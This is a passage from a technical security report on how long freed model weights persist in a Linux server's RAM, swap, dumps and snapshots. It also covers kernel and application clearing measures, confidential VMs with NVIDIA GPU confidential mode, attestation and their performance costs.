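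The clearing in step 3 keeps ordinary programs from reading each other's old data. It does not protect against a privileged reader, who can read the page while it is still on the free list.

Some programs replace malloc with allocators that hold on to much more memory, as PyTorch does with its pinned blocks. Chow and colleagues (2005) describe allocators that take one large pool from the system and release it only as a whole. When a program frees memory but a library keeps it, the kernel still counts that memory as in use.

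### How soon new data overwrites a freed page

A freed page keeps its contents until the kernel reuses it. How soon that happens depends partly on how much other memory is free. Suppose the example server's programs use 60 GB and the operator has just cleared the page cache, leaving 940 GB free. If logs and other files add 10 GB to the cache each day, and the kernel draws on its free pages evenly, about 130 GB of the weights will remain after a week and about 95 GB after a month.

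How quickly a server overwrites leftover data depends on how fast it takes up pages it has not used recently. A program that allocates and releases a gigabyte a thousand times a day may overwrite very little of that data, because the kernel tends to reuse recently freed pages first and may keep giving the program the same ones.

How long freed weights survive also depends on where their pages sit in the free lists. The kernel sorts free memory into blocks of different sizes, from a single page up to 4 MiB on most servers, and merges neighbouring free pages into larger blocks. It splits a large block for a small request only if it has no small block to use. Releasing a whole model creates many large blocks, so the weights may be among the last pages that small requests reach. On a host with two processors, each has its own part of the RAM and normally allocates from that part first, so weights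 next to the less busy processor may last longer.

### Measurements of data lifetime

In *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004) tracked passwords through a simulated PC. Their simulator, TaintBochs, marked each byte of a password as sensitive and extended the mark to every copy the software made. In one test, a user submitted a password to an Apache web server, which passed it to a short Perl program. After the request finished, at least eight buffers in the kernel, Apache and Perl still held the full password in plaintext. Chow and colleagues found no simple limit on how long data lasts in a freed buffer, partly because glibc's malloc sometimes reuses the oldest free blocks first and sometimes the newest.

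In their 2005 study, Chow and colleagues directly measured three lifetimes for data in ordinary programs, all starting when a program first writes the data. The "ideal" lifetime ends when the program last reads the data, the "secure deallocation" lifetime ends when the program frees it, and the "natural" lifetime ends when something overwrites it. In a 23-minute session with the Mozilla browser, these lifetimes averaged 11, 21 and 40 seconds, respectively. The browser freed about 94 MB of data it had written to its heap, and 14 MB of that was still intact at the end of the session.

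One reason they give is that a program may need more memory in one phase than in later ones, so it never reuses the surplus. A model server closely fits this description because loading can use tens of gigabytes of private buffers that serving doesn't need.

In the same study, Chow and colleagues also tested whole machines over several weeks. They used two desktops with 1 GB of RAM, one running Linux and the other Windows, and a Linux server with 256 MB. On Linux, a program filled 64 MB with 20-byte stamps, released the memory and exited. Windows clears freed process pages when it is idle, so the Windows version sent 4 MB of stamps through kernel buffers.

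Between 2 and 4 MB of stamps remained immediately afterward, and between 23 KB and 3 MB after 14 days. Most of the data on the Linux machines therefore disappeared almost at once. But the machine with the most left after two weeks still held at least three quarters of what had survived the first few moments. The Linux server kept 23 KB after 14 days and about 7 KB after 28, mostly in gaps between small kernel objects. Such gaps are at most a few hundred bytes long, so they could hold only tiny fragments of a model.

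Restarting did not reliably clear the memory either. A restart without cutting the power left most of the RAM intact on the tested machines, and some laptops kept many stamps even after 30 seconds without power. An operator returning a rented machine should therefore not rely on a reboot to erase its memory.

These studies are more than twenty years old. Linux has since replaced the allocator that left those gaps, although its successor also packs small objects into shared pages. The biggest difference is the amount of RAM. A desktop with 1 GB soon uses all of it, overwriting freed data, so a much larger share of that data could survive on a server with a terabyte.

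Later studies on Windows found both long and short lifetimes. Schuster's *The impact of Microsoft Windows pool allocation strategies on memory forensics* (2008) reports that under the best conditions, more than 90 per cent of the information about finished processes in one area of kernel memory survived for 24 hours. The same paper describes a 2007 experiment in which Solomon and colleagues ran between 100 and 1,500 test processes at once on Windows XP, and most pages of process memory lasted less than five minutes. The two tests covered different kinds of memory, but their results are consistent with load largely determining lifetime.

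The closest recent measurement concerns prompts rather than weights. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran four open models, with files of 2.8 to 9.1 GB, in software for personal computers. They put a random marker in each prompt and found several plaintext copies of it in the program's memory after the model answered. Clearing buffers reduced the number of copies but didn't eliminate them.

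There appears to be no published measurement of how long freed model weights last on a server with hundreds of gigabytes of RAM. Weights that survive in memory can be valuable. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 small models from main memory and GPU memory and ran them again. Until someone measures how long weights last on large hosts, an assessor should assume that freed weights remain unless the operator has taken steps to clear them.

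### Clearing pages as the kernel frees them

If an administrator starts Linux with the option init_on_free=1, the kernel fills pages with zeros as it frees them. Potapenko (2019), in *mm*, the patch that introduced the option, says that people who worry about memory forensics had regularly asked for it. The option is off by default, but whoever builds the kernel can change the default. The line beginning "mem auto-init" in the kernel's start-up log shows whether the option is on.

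The patch clears pages in a function they pass through on their way to the free lists, so it covers the page cache and tmpfs as well as process memory. The 2005 prototype from Chow and colleagues covered less. It treated data from files as non-sensitive because a copy was already on disk, and for simplicity it ignored encrypted filesystems. On a server with encrypted disks, it would have skipped the page cache, which is often the largest plaintext copy of the weights.

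The option leaves some memory uncleared. Potapenko lists two kinds of small kernel objects that the kernel never clears, but these are unlikely to contain weights. Huge pages that an administrator reserved in advance matter more, because they normally return to a separate pool without going through the general free lists. The option also does not clear memory that still has an owner, such as cached files, freed heap blocks that malloc keeps, or PyTorch's unused pinned blocks.

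A similar option, init_on_alloc, clears memory when the kernel allocates it, so freed weights stay intact until their memory is reused. Several Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, Arch and Debian, appeared to enable it by default, according to *init_on_alloc/init_on_free boot options*, a 2020 mailing list exchange. An assessor who finds only init_on_alloc=1 should not count it as protection for freed weights.

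Clearing on free takes extra time, as the patch's two benchmarks show:

| Test | init_on_free | init_on_alloc |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling Linux, total time | +8.38% | −0.13% |
| Compiling Linux, time in the kernel | +24.42% | +0.57% |
| hackbench (a scheduler benchmark), time in the kernel | +7.62% | +7.75% |

According to the help text in the accepted version of the Linux kernel's *mm*, init_on_free reduces performance by 3 to 5 per cent in most cases and by up to 8 per cent in artificial tests. It reduces performance more than init_on_alloc does because freed memory has often left the processor's cache. With init_on_alloc, the program is about to use the memory anyway, so bringing it into the cache is less wasteful.

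Chow and colleagues reported a much smaller slowdown with their prototype, which compiled Linux in 185 seconds instead of 183. The prototype waited up to about five seconds before clearing a page, and by then the kernel had often overwritten it with new data. The standard option clears every page immediately, even one that the kernel will soon overwrite.

Neither benchmark resembles a model server. Compiling software starts and ends thousands of short processes, which constantly free memory, while a server that runs one model for weeks does most of its work on the GPU and frees comparatively little. Clearing 140 GB at 10 GB per second takes 14 seconds, and most of that clearing happens when the operator empties the cache or stops the server. The option probably slows such a machine very little, although this needs testing with real requests.

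If restarting the host with a new option isn't practical, an operator can run a program that requests most of the free memory, writes to every page and then exits. The kernel has to clear each page before the program receives it. On the example host, clearing 850 of the 940 GB would take about a minute and a half at the same speed. The program has to leave enough memory for the server, and any page it doesn't receive keeps its old contents.

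### Wiping buffers in the application

An application can also overwrite a buffer before freeing it. This works even if malloc or another library keeps the freed memory for reuse, and it requires no kernel changes. However, it can fail in several ways.

In C and C++, programmers usually wipe memory by calling memset, but the compiler may remove the call if the program doesn't use the buffer afterward. Chow and colleagues noted in 2004 that compilers from Borland, Microsoft and GNU all did this, and that the problem had affected cryptographic libraries written by experienced programmers. The C library now has functions such as explicit_bzero, calls to which the compiler must not remove. PyTorch's zero_(), which fills a tensor with zeros, doesn't have this problem when a Python program calls it.

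vLLM's eager strategy reads each 4.7 GB file into a Python bytes object, which a program has no ordinary way to overwrite. The program can only release the object, so the kernel has to clear the memory.

Overwriting a tensor that points into a privately mapped file with zeros leaves the plaintext weights in the page cache, because copy-on-write puts the zeros into new pages. Wiping the whole 140 GB example model this way would also fill another 140 GB of anonymous memory with zeros.

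Even a successful wipe erases only one copy of the weights. Suppose a worker loads a file eagerly, takes its 117 MB share of a matrix's columns, sends it to the GPU and then overwrites the buffer holding that share. The full 470 MB matrix is still in the page cache. It may also remain in the block that held the file and in the separate tensor that safetensors made from it, and the GPU driver's staging buffer may still hold the last few megabytes sent. The worker's code can easily reach only some of these copies.

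The wipe also has to run, but the server's clean-up code never starts if the server crashes or the kernel kills it because memory is short. The server's pages then go to the free lists with their contents intact, unless init_on_free is on.

Chow and colleagues recommended clearing memory at every level, because the application can identify sensitive data and clear it as soon as it is no longer needed, while the kernel can clear what the application misses. In their tests, a C library modified to clear every heap block on release slowed programs by less than 7 per cent. Clearing only in the kernel worked well for short-lived programs, but a model server may keep freed heap memory for weeks. Its loader can call glibc's malloc_trim after loading to return unused heap pages to the kernel, where init_on_free will clear them.

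### Copies that leave RAM

Weights can also be copied out of the memory that the server manages when the kernel needs space or someone saves the state of a program or machine. The copy may outlast the one in RAM, and clearing RAM does not affect it.

| Where the copy goes | Weights that can enter it | Setting that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap on disk | Private copies, freed heap memory that a library is keeping, and tmpfs files without noswap | No swap on the host, or memory.swap.max=0 for the control groups that hold the weights |
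| Compressed swap | The same | The same |
| Hibernation image | Any memory in use, including pinned and locked pages | The nohibernate boot option |
| Core dump of a process | Private copies, some mapped files and some pinned memory | Turning off storage in the program that handles core dumps |
| Crash dump of the kernel | Up to all of RAM, including freed pages, depending on the filter | Turning off kdump, or a filter that excludes file, user and free pages |
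| Snapshot of a virtual machine's memory | All of the guest's memory, including freed pages | Only the host's operator can prevent it |

**Swap.** The kernel treats freed heap memory that malloc keeps for reuse like any other process memory, and because nothing reads it, it is a likely candidate for swapping. Clean file pages, pinned pages and pages on the free lists don't go to swap. After the kernel reads a page back into RAM, or the process exits, the old copy usually stays on the disk until other data overwrites it. Turning swap off doesn't erase that copy. If the host needs swap, encrypting it with a new random key at each boot makes old contents unreadable after a restart.

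The control group setting has to cover every group that owns some of the weights, including the group of any separate container that decrypted them into tmpfs.

**Compressed swap.** Linux can compress idle pages and keep them in RAM, which is faster than swapping them to disk. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks on Memory Compression* (2021) notes that Fedora enables one version of this, zram, by default. zram appears to the system as a swap disk but stores its data in RAM. The pages are not encrypted, so a privileged reader can still recover the weights. The "VmSwap" figure in /proc/PID/status includes the process's compressed pages, even though they are still in host memory. Another version, zswap, stores compressed pages in RAM and can later move them to an ordinary swap disk.

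A hibernating machine saves its memory to disk and switches off. Chow and colleagues point out that hibernation ignores memory locks, so pinned buffers and layers locked with mlock can reach the disk even though they would never go to swap. Linux first tries to discard cached files to shrink the image, but some may remain. Servers rarely hibernate, so this matters mostly for laptops and workstations that run local models.

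When a process crashes, Linux can save its memory to a file called a core dump for debugging. By default, the dump includes anonymous memory but leaves out mapped files that the process has only read. If the process has written to a private mapping, the kernel normally saves the entire mapping, so changing one number in a privately mapped 4.7 GB weight file can put the whole file into the dump. Whether pinned memory is included depends on how the program allocated it.

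Many administrators set the core file size limit to zero to prevent dumps. That works if the kernel writes the file itself. Many distributions configure the kernel to pass the dump to another program, in which case the kernel doesn't enforce the limit and the administrator should configure that program. For systemd-coredump, the setting is Storage=none. A program can also exclude particular buffers from its own dumps by marking them with MADV_DONTDUMP.

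If the kernel crashes, kdump can start a small second kernel that saves the first one's memory to a crash dump file. A common filter setting, level 31, leaves out zero-filled pages, cached files, user memory and free pages. That removes most of the weights, but buffers allocated by the GPU driver may count as kernel memory and stay in the file. Lower levels keep more, and level 0 keeps everything, including weights in freed pages. Operators who need crash dumps can limit this exposure by using level 31 and storing the files on an encrypted disk.

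**Virtual machine snapshots.** A hypervisor can save a guest's memory when it suspends the guest or takes a full snapshot, and it copies the memory to another host when it migrates a running guest. As Chow and colleagues explain, it can do this without notifying the guest, so the guest's memory locks and encrypted swap don't prevent it. The hypervisor often can't tell which pages the guest has freed, so it may save those too. If the guest uses init_on_free, the freed pages contain only zeros.

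A customer should ask the provider to limit snapshots to disks and to turn off suspension and live migration. Attaching a physical GPU directly to the guest often prevents suspension and migration anyway, because the hypervisor can't save the GPU's state. It also usually forces the host to pin all of the guest's memory, which keeps that memory out of the host's swap. Newer drivers and virtual GPUs can support both operations, so the customer should check with the provider instead of relying on the hardware to block them.

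## What processor memory encryption changes

The measures above limit how much plaintext is in host memory and how long it stays there. A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the hypervisor. It leaves the plaintext copies in place but stops the cloud provider from reading them. Confidential VMs on GPU servers usually use Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

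### What each reader can see

The processor encrypts the VM's data before writing it to the RAM modules and decrypts it when reading it back. According to Asad and Grunseid, neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system ever has the key, and the hardware also detects attempts to alter or remap the memory. Software inside the VM works with plaintext, so the page cache, memory mapping and tmpfs behave as they would on an ordinary server. If root on the host tries to read one of the VM's private pages, the read either returns ciphertext or is refused, depending on the processor and its settings.

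The VM also has some shared pages, which the hypervisor and devices can read. Traffic to an ordinary virtual disk or network card passes through these pages, so any data the VM does not encrypt before writing it to disk reaches the provider as plaintext. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that TDX does not protect the filesystem automatically, so the user has to encrypt it inside the VM, for example with LUKS.

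The table shows what two kinds of privileged reader could obtain from a confidential VM with a GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

| Copy of the weights | Root on the host, or the hypervisor's operator | Root inside the VM |
|---|---|---|
| VM's page cache, when the VM decrypts the disk | Ciphertext or no access | Plaintext |
| Host's page cache for the virtual disk | Ciphertext if the VM decrypts the disk, plaintext if the host does | No direct access, but can read the same files |
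| Decrypted files in the VM's tmpfs | Ciphertext or no access | Plaintext |
| Private copies, offloaded layers and sleeping models | Ciphertext or no access | Plaintext |
| Freed but intact pages | Ciphertext or no access | Plaintext |
| Buffer for transfers to the GPU | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, with the plaintext source elsewhere in the VM |
| Swap and core dumps on the virtual disk | Plaintext, unless the VM encrypts them | Plaintext |
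| Snapshot of the VM's memory | Ciphertext, if the host can make one at all | Not applicable |
| GPU memory | No access | Plaintext, through software that root controls |

The second row is easy to overlook when moving an existing server into a confidential VM, because the VM's memory encryption does not cover the host's page cache.

Clearing caches and buffers inside the VM still limits what an attacker could read after breaking into the serving software and gaining root in the VM, but it no longer matters much against the provider.

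### A transfer to the GPU

A GPU cannot read a confidential VM's private memory, so NVIDIA's confidential mode replaces the ordinary staging buffer with a bounce buffer, which is shared memory outside the protected region that holds only encrypted data. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *PipeLLM*, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the manufacturer, describe the process:

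1. When the VM starts, the NVIDIA driver and the GPU agree on a secret session key.
2. The serving program asks CUDA to copy weights from private memory, using the same call as on any other machine.
3. The CUDA library encrypts the data on the CPU with AES-GCM. Each message also uses a counter value, which the CPU and GPU track separately, so a message that someone records and sends again fails the GPU's check.
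4. The library puts the ciphertext in the bounce buffer.
5. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by direct memory access. Its copy engine, the hardware that moves data, decrypts it, checks that nobody has changed it and writes the plaintext into protected GPU memory.

When Asad and Grunseid traced transfers from the GPU to the host, the driver handled about 517 KB at a time. If it uses the same size for transfers to the GPU, each GPU on the example server would receive its 35 GB in about 68,000 pieces. The last piece may stay in the bounce buffer after loading, as it does in an ordinary staging buffer, but it is ciphertext. The hypervisor cannot access the session key, and the system destroys the key when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

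The provider can still learn something from the traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the confidential mode, concludes that the mode protects bulk data but not always the context around it. Weights are bulk data, so the exposed context is more likely to reveal when and how the model runs than what its parameters are.

Confidential mode also affects several of the loading methods described earlier. In its release notes for August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) lists these restrictions:

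- Programs cannot pin memory they already have with cudaHostRegister. Asad and Grunseid go further and report that VMs in this mode do not support pinned host buffers at all on their system. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that pinning keeps offloaded layers out of swap, and should turn off swap inside the VM or encrypt it.
- GPUDirect RDMA, which lets other devices read and write GPU memory directly, does not work. GPUDirect Storage needs similar access, so it is probably unavailable too, and the weights have to pass through the VM's memory.
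- CUDA IPC does not work in the mode for eight Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100). This should rule out vLLM's weight cache daemon there.

NVIDIA also limits how many GPUs a confidential VM can have. On Hopper, it supports either one GPU per VM or all eight GPUs of a particular server design, so the example's four 80 GB GPUs could not share a VM. On Blackwell, the next generation, it supports up to eight per VM.

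In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, data crosses the links between GPUs unencrypted, so loading with fastsafetensors would put plaintext weights on those links. Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs.

### The direct path

The bounce buffer exists because the GPU can't access the VM's private memory. Two newer standards let the GPU transfer data directly to and from that memory. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential VM verify a device and then accept it as trusted, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link between them in hardware. The CPU no longer has to encrypt each piece and copy it into shared memory, so there is no buffer from which the provider could read even the ciphertext.

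The direct path requires support from the CPU, the GPU, the firmware, the drivers and any PCIe switch between the two processors. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur first present it as an option for Blackwell GPUs with "supported firmware and driver releases", but later describe it as a future feature. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system, which had B200 GPUs and a recent Intel Xeon processor. An operator should therefore plan for a bounce buffer unless the server's supplier can show that the direct path is running.

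The direct path would make transfers faster, but it would not reduce the amount of plaintext inside the VM. It could increase it, because Asad and Grunseid expect the direct path to make fast transfers from pinned buffers possible again. Those buffers would hold plaintext in private memory, where root inside the VM could read it.

### Encryption of GPU memory

Sources disagree about whether the weights are also encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid state that they are. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that confidential mode controls who can read this memory but leaves plaintext in it, because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much. CloakLM is a defence against this weakness, so its developers have some reason to emphasise it.

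NVIDIA's documents mostly support Jain and colleagues on the large data-centre GPUs. The white paper describes the GPU decrypting data as it arrives and then processing it. The 2025 release notes specify that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with separate memory chips, encrypts traffic to and from its memory. The entries for Hopper and the B200 don't mention this. The difference may be because the H100's processor and memory are in a single package, where the connections between them are harder to reach.

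NVIDIA's wording is less precise elsewhere. The white paper mentions in passing keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", and an NVIDIA blog post refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads", which could refer to the CPU's memory alone. Asad and Grunseid's measurements don't confirm their claim either. The encrypted paths they analyse are PCIe copies, commands to the GPU and links between GPUs, and they found almost no slowdown in computation on the GPU.

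The RTX PRO 6000 probably encrypts its memory, while Hopper GPUs and the B200 probably rely on access control. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin system "protects" GPU memory but doesn't specify how. The difference matters to someone who can physically open the server, but not to the hypervisor's operator, because the GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory either way.

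Memory encryption also protects host memory less well against someone with physical access to the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the PCIe or memory bus, among the threats that confidential mode should withstand, but exclude sophisticated ones. Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the memory encryption of confidential VMs on Intel and AMD processors. A remote administrator can't carry out these attacks, but a cloud provider has physical access to its own machines. A company with very valuable weights therefore has to consider who can enter the data centre and how closely the provider supervises them.

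### NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models

A confidential VM is useful for protecting weights only if the key reaches the right VM. Attestation provides the necessary check. The hardware produces a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded, which someone elsewhere can verify before sending any secrets. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how a model provider can use this to run a private model on another company's servers:

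1. The model provider prepares an encrypted VM image containing the serving software, encrypts the model and keeps control of the keys.
2. The company that operates the servers starts the image on approved hardware. The processor measures the software it loads, producing a cryptographic fingerprint.
3. The VM presents evidence from the CPU and GPU, and a verification service compares it with known good values.
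4. If the evidence meets the model provider's policy, a key-release service sends the model key into the VM.
5. Software in the VM decrypts the model and loads it onto the GPU through the encrypted channel.

The operator can shut down the VM or refuse to start it, but never receives the plaintext weights or the key. According to NVIDIA, the design also protects the model from the customer whose data it processes. This suits a company that wants to run its model inside a bank or hospital without handing over the weights. Red Hat describes a similar sequence in which users also verify the VM before sending it any private data.

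Decrypting inside the VM creates the same copies as decrypting on an ordinary server, and they last just as long. NVIDIA requires every component that can access plaintext weights, including any helper container or monitoring agent that can read the model directory, to be inside the attested boundary.

Attestation identifies the software in the VM but doesn't show that it is safe. An image that lets the server's operator log in as root would pass the check if the model provider had approved it, and the operator could then read every copy of the weights. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the model provider responsible for hardening the image. At a minimum, this means giving nobody else a root login or debugging shell, turning off core dumps and unencrypted swap, and keeping weights and keys out of the logs.

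The amount of software in the VM makes this harder. Chrapek and colleagues note that TDX users have to trust the VM's entire operating system and its services. Intel's older SGX protects a single process and uses a much smaller supporting library, but they found it considerably harder to use for complex programs. NVIDIA's version of the design for Kubernetes keeps the VM's operating system as small as possible.

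Attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. If an attacker gains root a week later through a flaw in the serving program, the model key is already in the VM, and the attestation report from start-up doesn't show what the VM is now running. Removing the key and unneeded plaintext after loading limits the damage.

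### What confidential mode costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to nearly 90 per cent, depending mostly on how often data has to cross the encrypted link between the CPU and GPU.

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a server with one H100 that constantly switched between three models of 16 to 27 GB and could keep only one loaded at a time. In 20-minute runs with various patterns of requests, latency was 20 to 30 per cent lower without confidential mode, and throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher. This means that turning confidential mode on raised latency by about 25 to 43 per cent and cut throughput by about 31 to 41 per cent.

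With a deadline of 40 seconds, the server answered 50 per cent of requests in time with confidential mode and 70 per cent without it. With 80 seconds, both figures were above 90 per cent. Loading caused the difference between the modes. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate in both.

Asad and Grunseid instead measured models whose weights stayed on the GPUs. They ran each test with and without confidential protection on the same disks and GPUs, using one server with eight B200s. For long answers, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 per cent of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight, because encrypting the traffic between GPUs takes time. When answers were only 256 tokens long, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14 per cent.

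They also found losses of 34 to 39 per cent with an unmodified version of SGLang, even though the weights never moved. In confidential mode, the program had to wait for each new token to be copied back to the host before continuing. After SGLang was changed to overlap this copying with computation, the loss on a single GPU was usually around 1 per cent or less. An operator who sees a large slowdown with a model that fits on the GPU should check the software version before attributing the slowdown to the hardware.

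Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but other results are close to theirs. NVIDIA, which has a similar interest, measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent on its newer B300 GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found losses of 4 to 8 per cent on an H100.

The slowdown is far greater when weights must cross the link on every forward pass. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, a 132 GB model, on a single 80 GB H100 with part of the model offloaded to host memory. Confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 88.2 per cent, as the transfer rate fell from about 64 to 6 GB per second. Their system, PipeLLM, predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance, which kept the loss below 19.6 per cent in their tests.

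The CPU's encryption speed limits how fast data can be transferred to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large transfers to one B200, and found that each GPU's encrypted session runs on a single CPU core. Using more threads reduced the speed, to 5.4 GB per second with 16 threads, so a loader that relies on many simultaneous transfers to be fast on an ordinary server may need different settings in confidential mode. In another of their tests, the speed was only 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. They don't explain why one test reached 10 GB per second and the other only 3.5, so an operator should measure the speed on their own server.

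At these speeds, loading the example's weights would take at least 3.5 to 10 seconds, with 35 GB going to each GPU in parallel. That time is negligible on a server that runs for weeks. Offloading 40 GB of the model would slow the server much more, because each GPU would have to receive 10 GB per forward pass. Each transfer would take 1 to 3 seconds, instead of the 0.4 seconds estimated earlier for an ordinary server.

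Confidential mode therefore weakens the main argument for keeping weights in host memory. Waking the example model from level 1 sleep would take at least 3.5 to 10 seconds instead of 1.4, because the weights must be encrypted again. With fast drives, reading the model from storage takes about 6 seconds, and much of that can overlap with encryption, so an operator can discard the host copy and lose little or no time at the next start.
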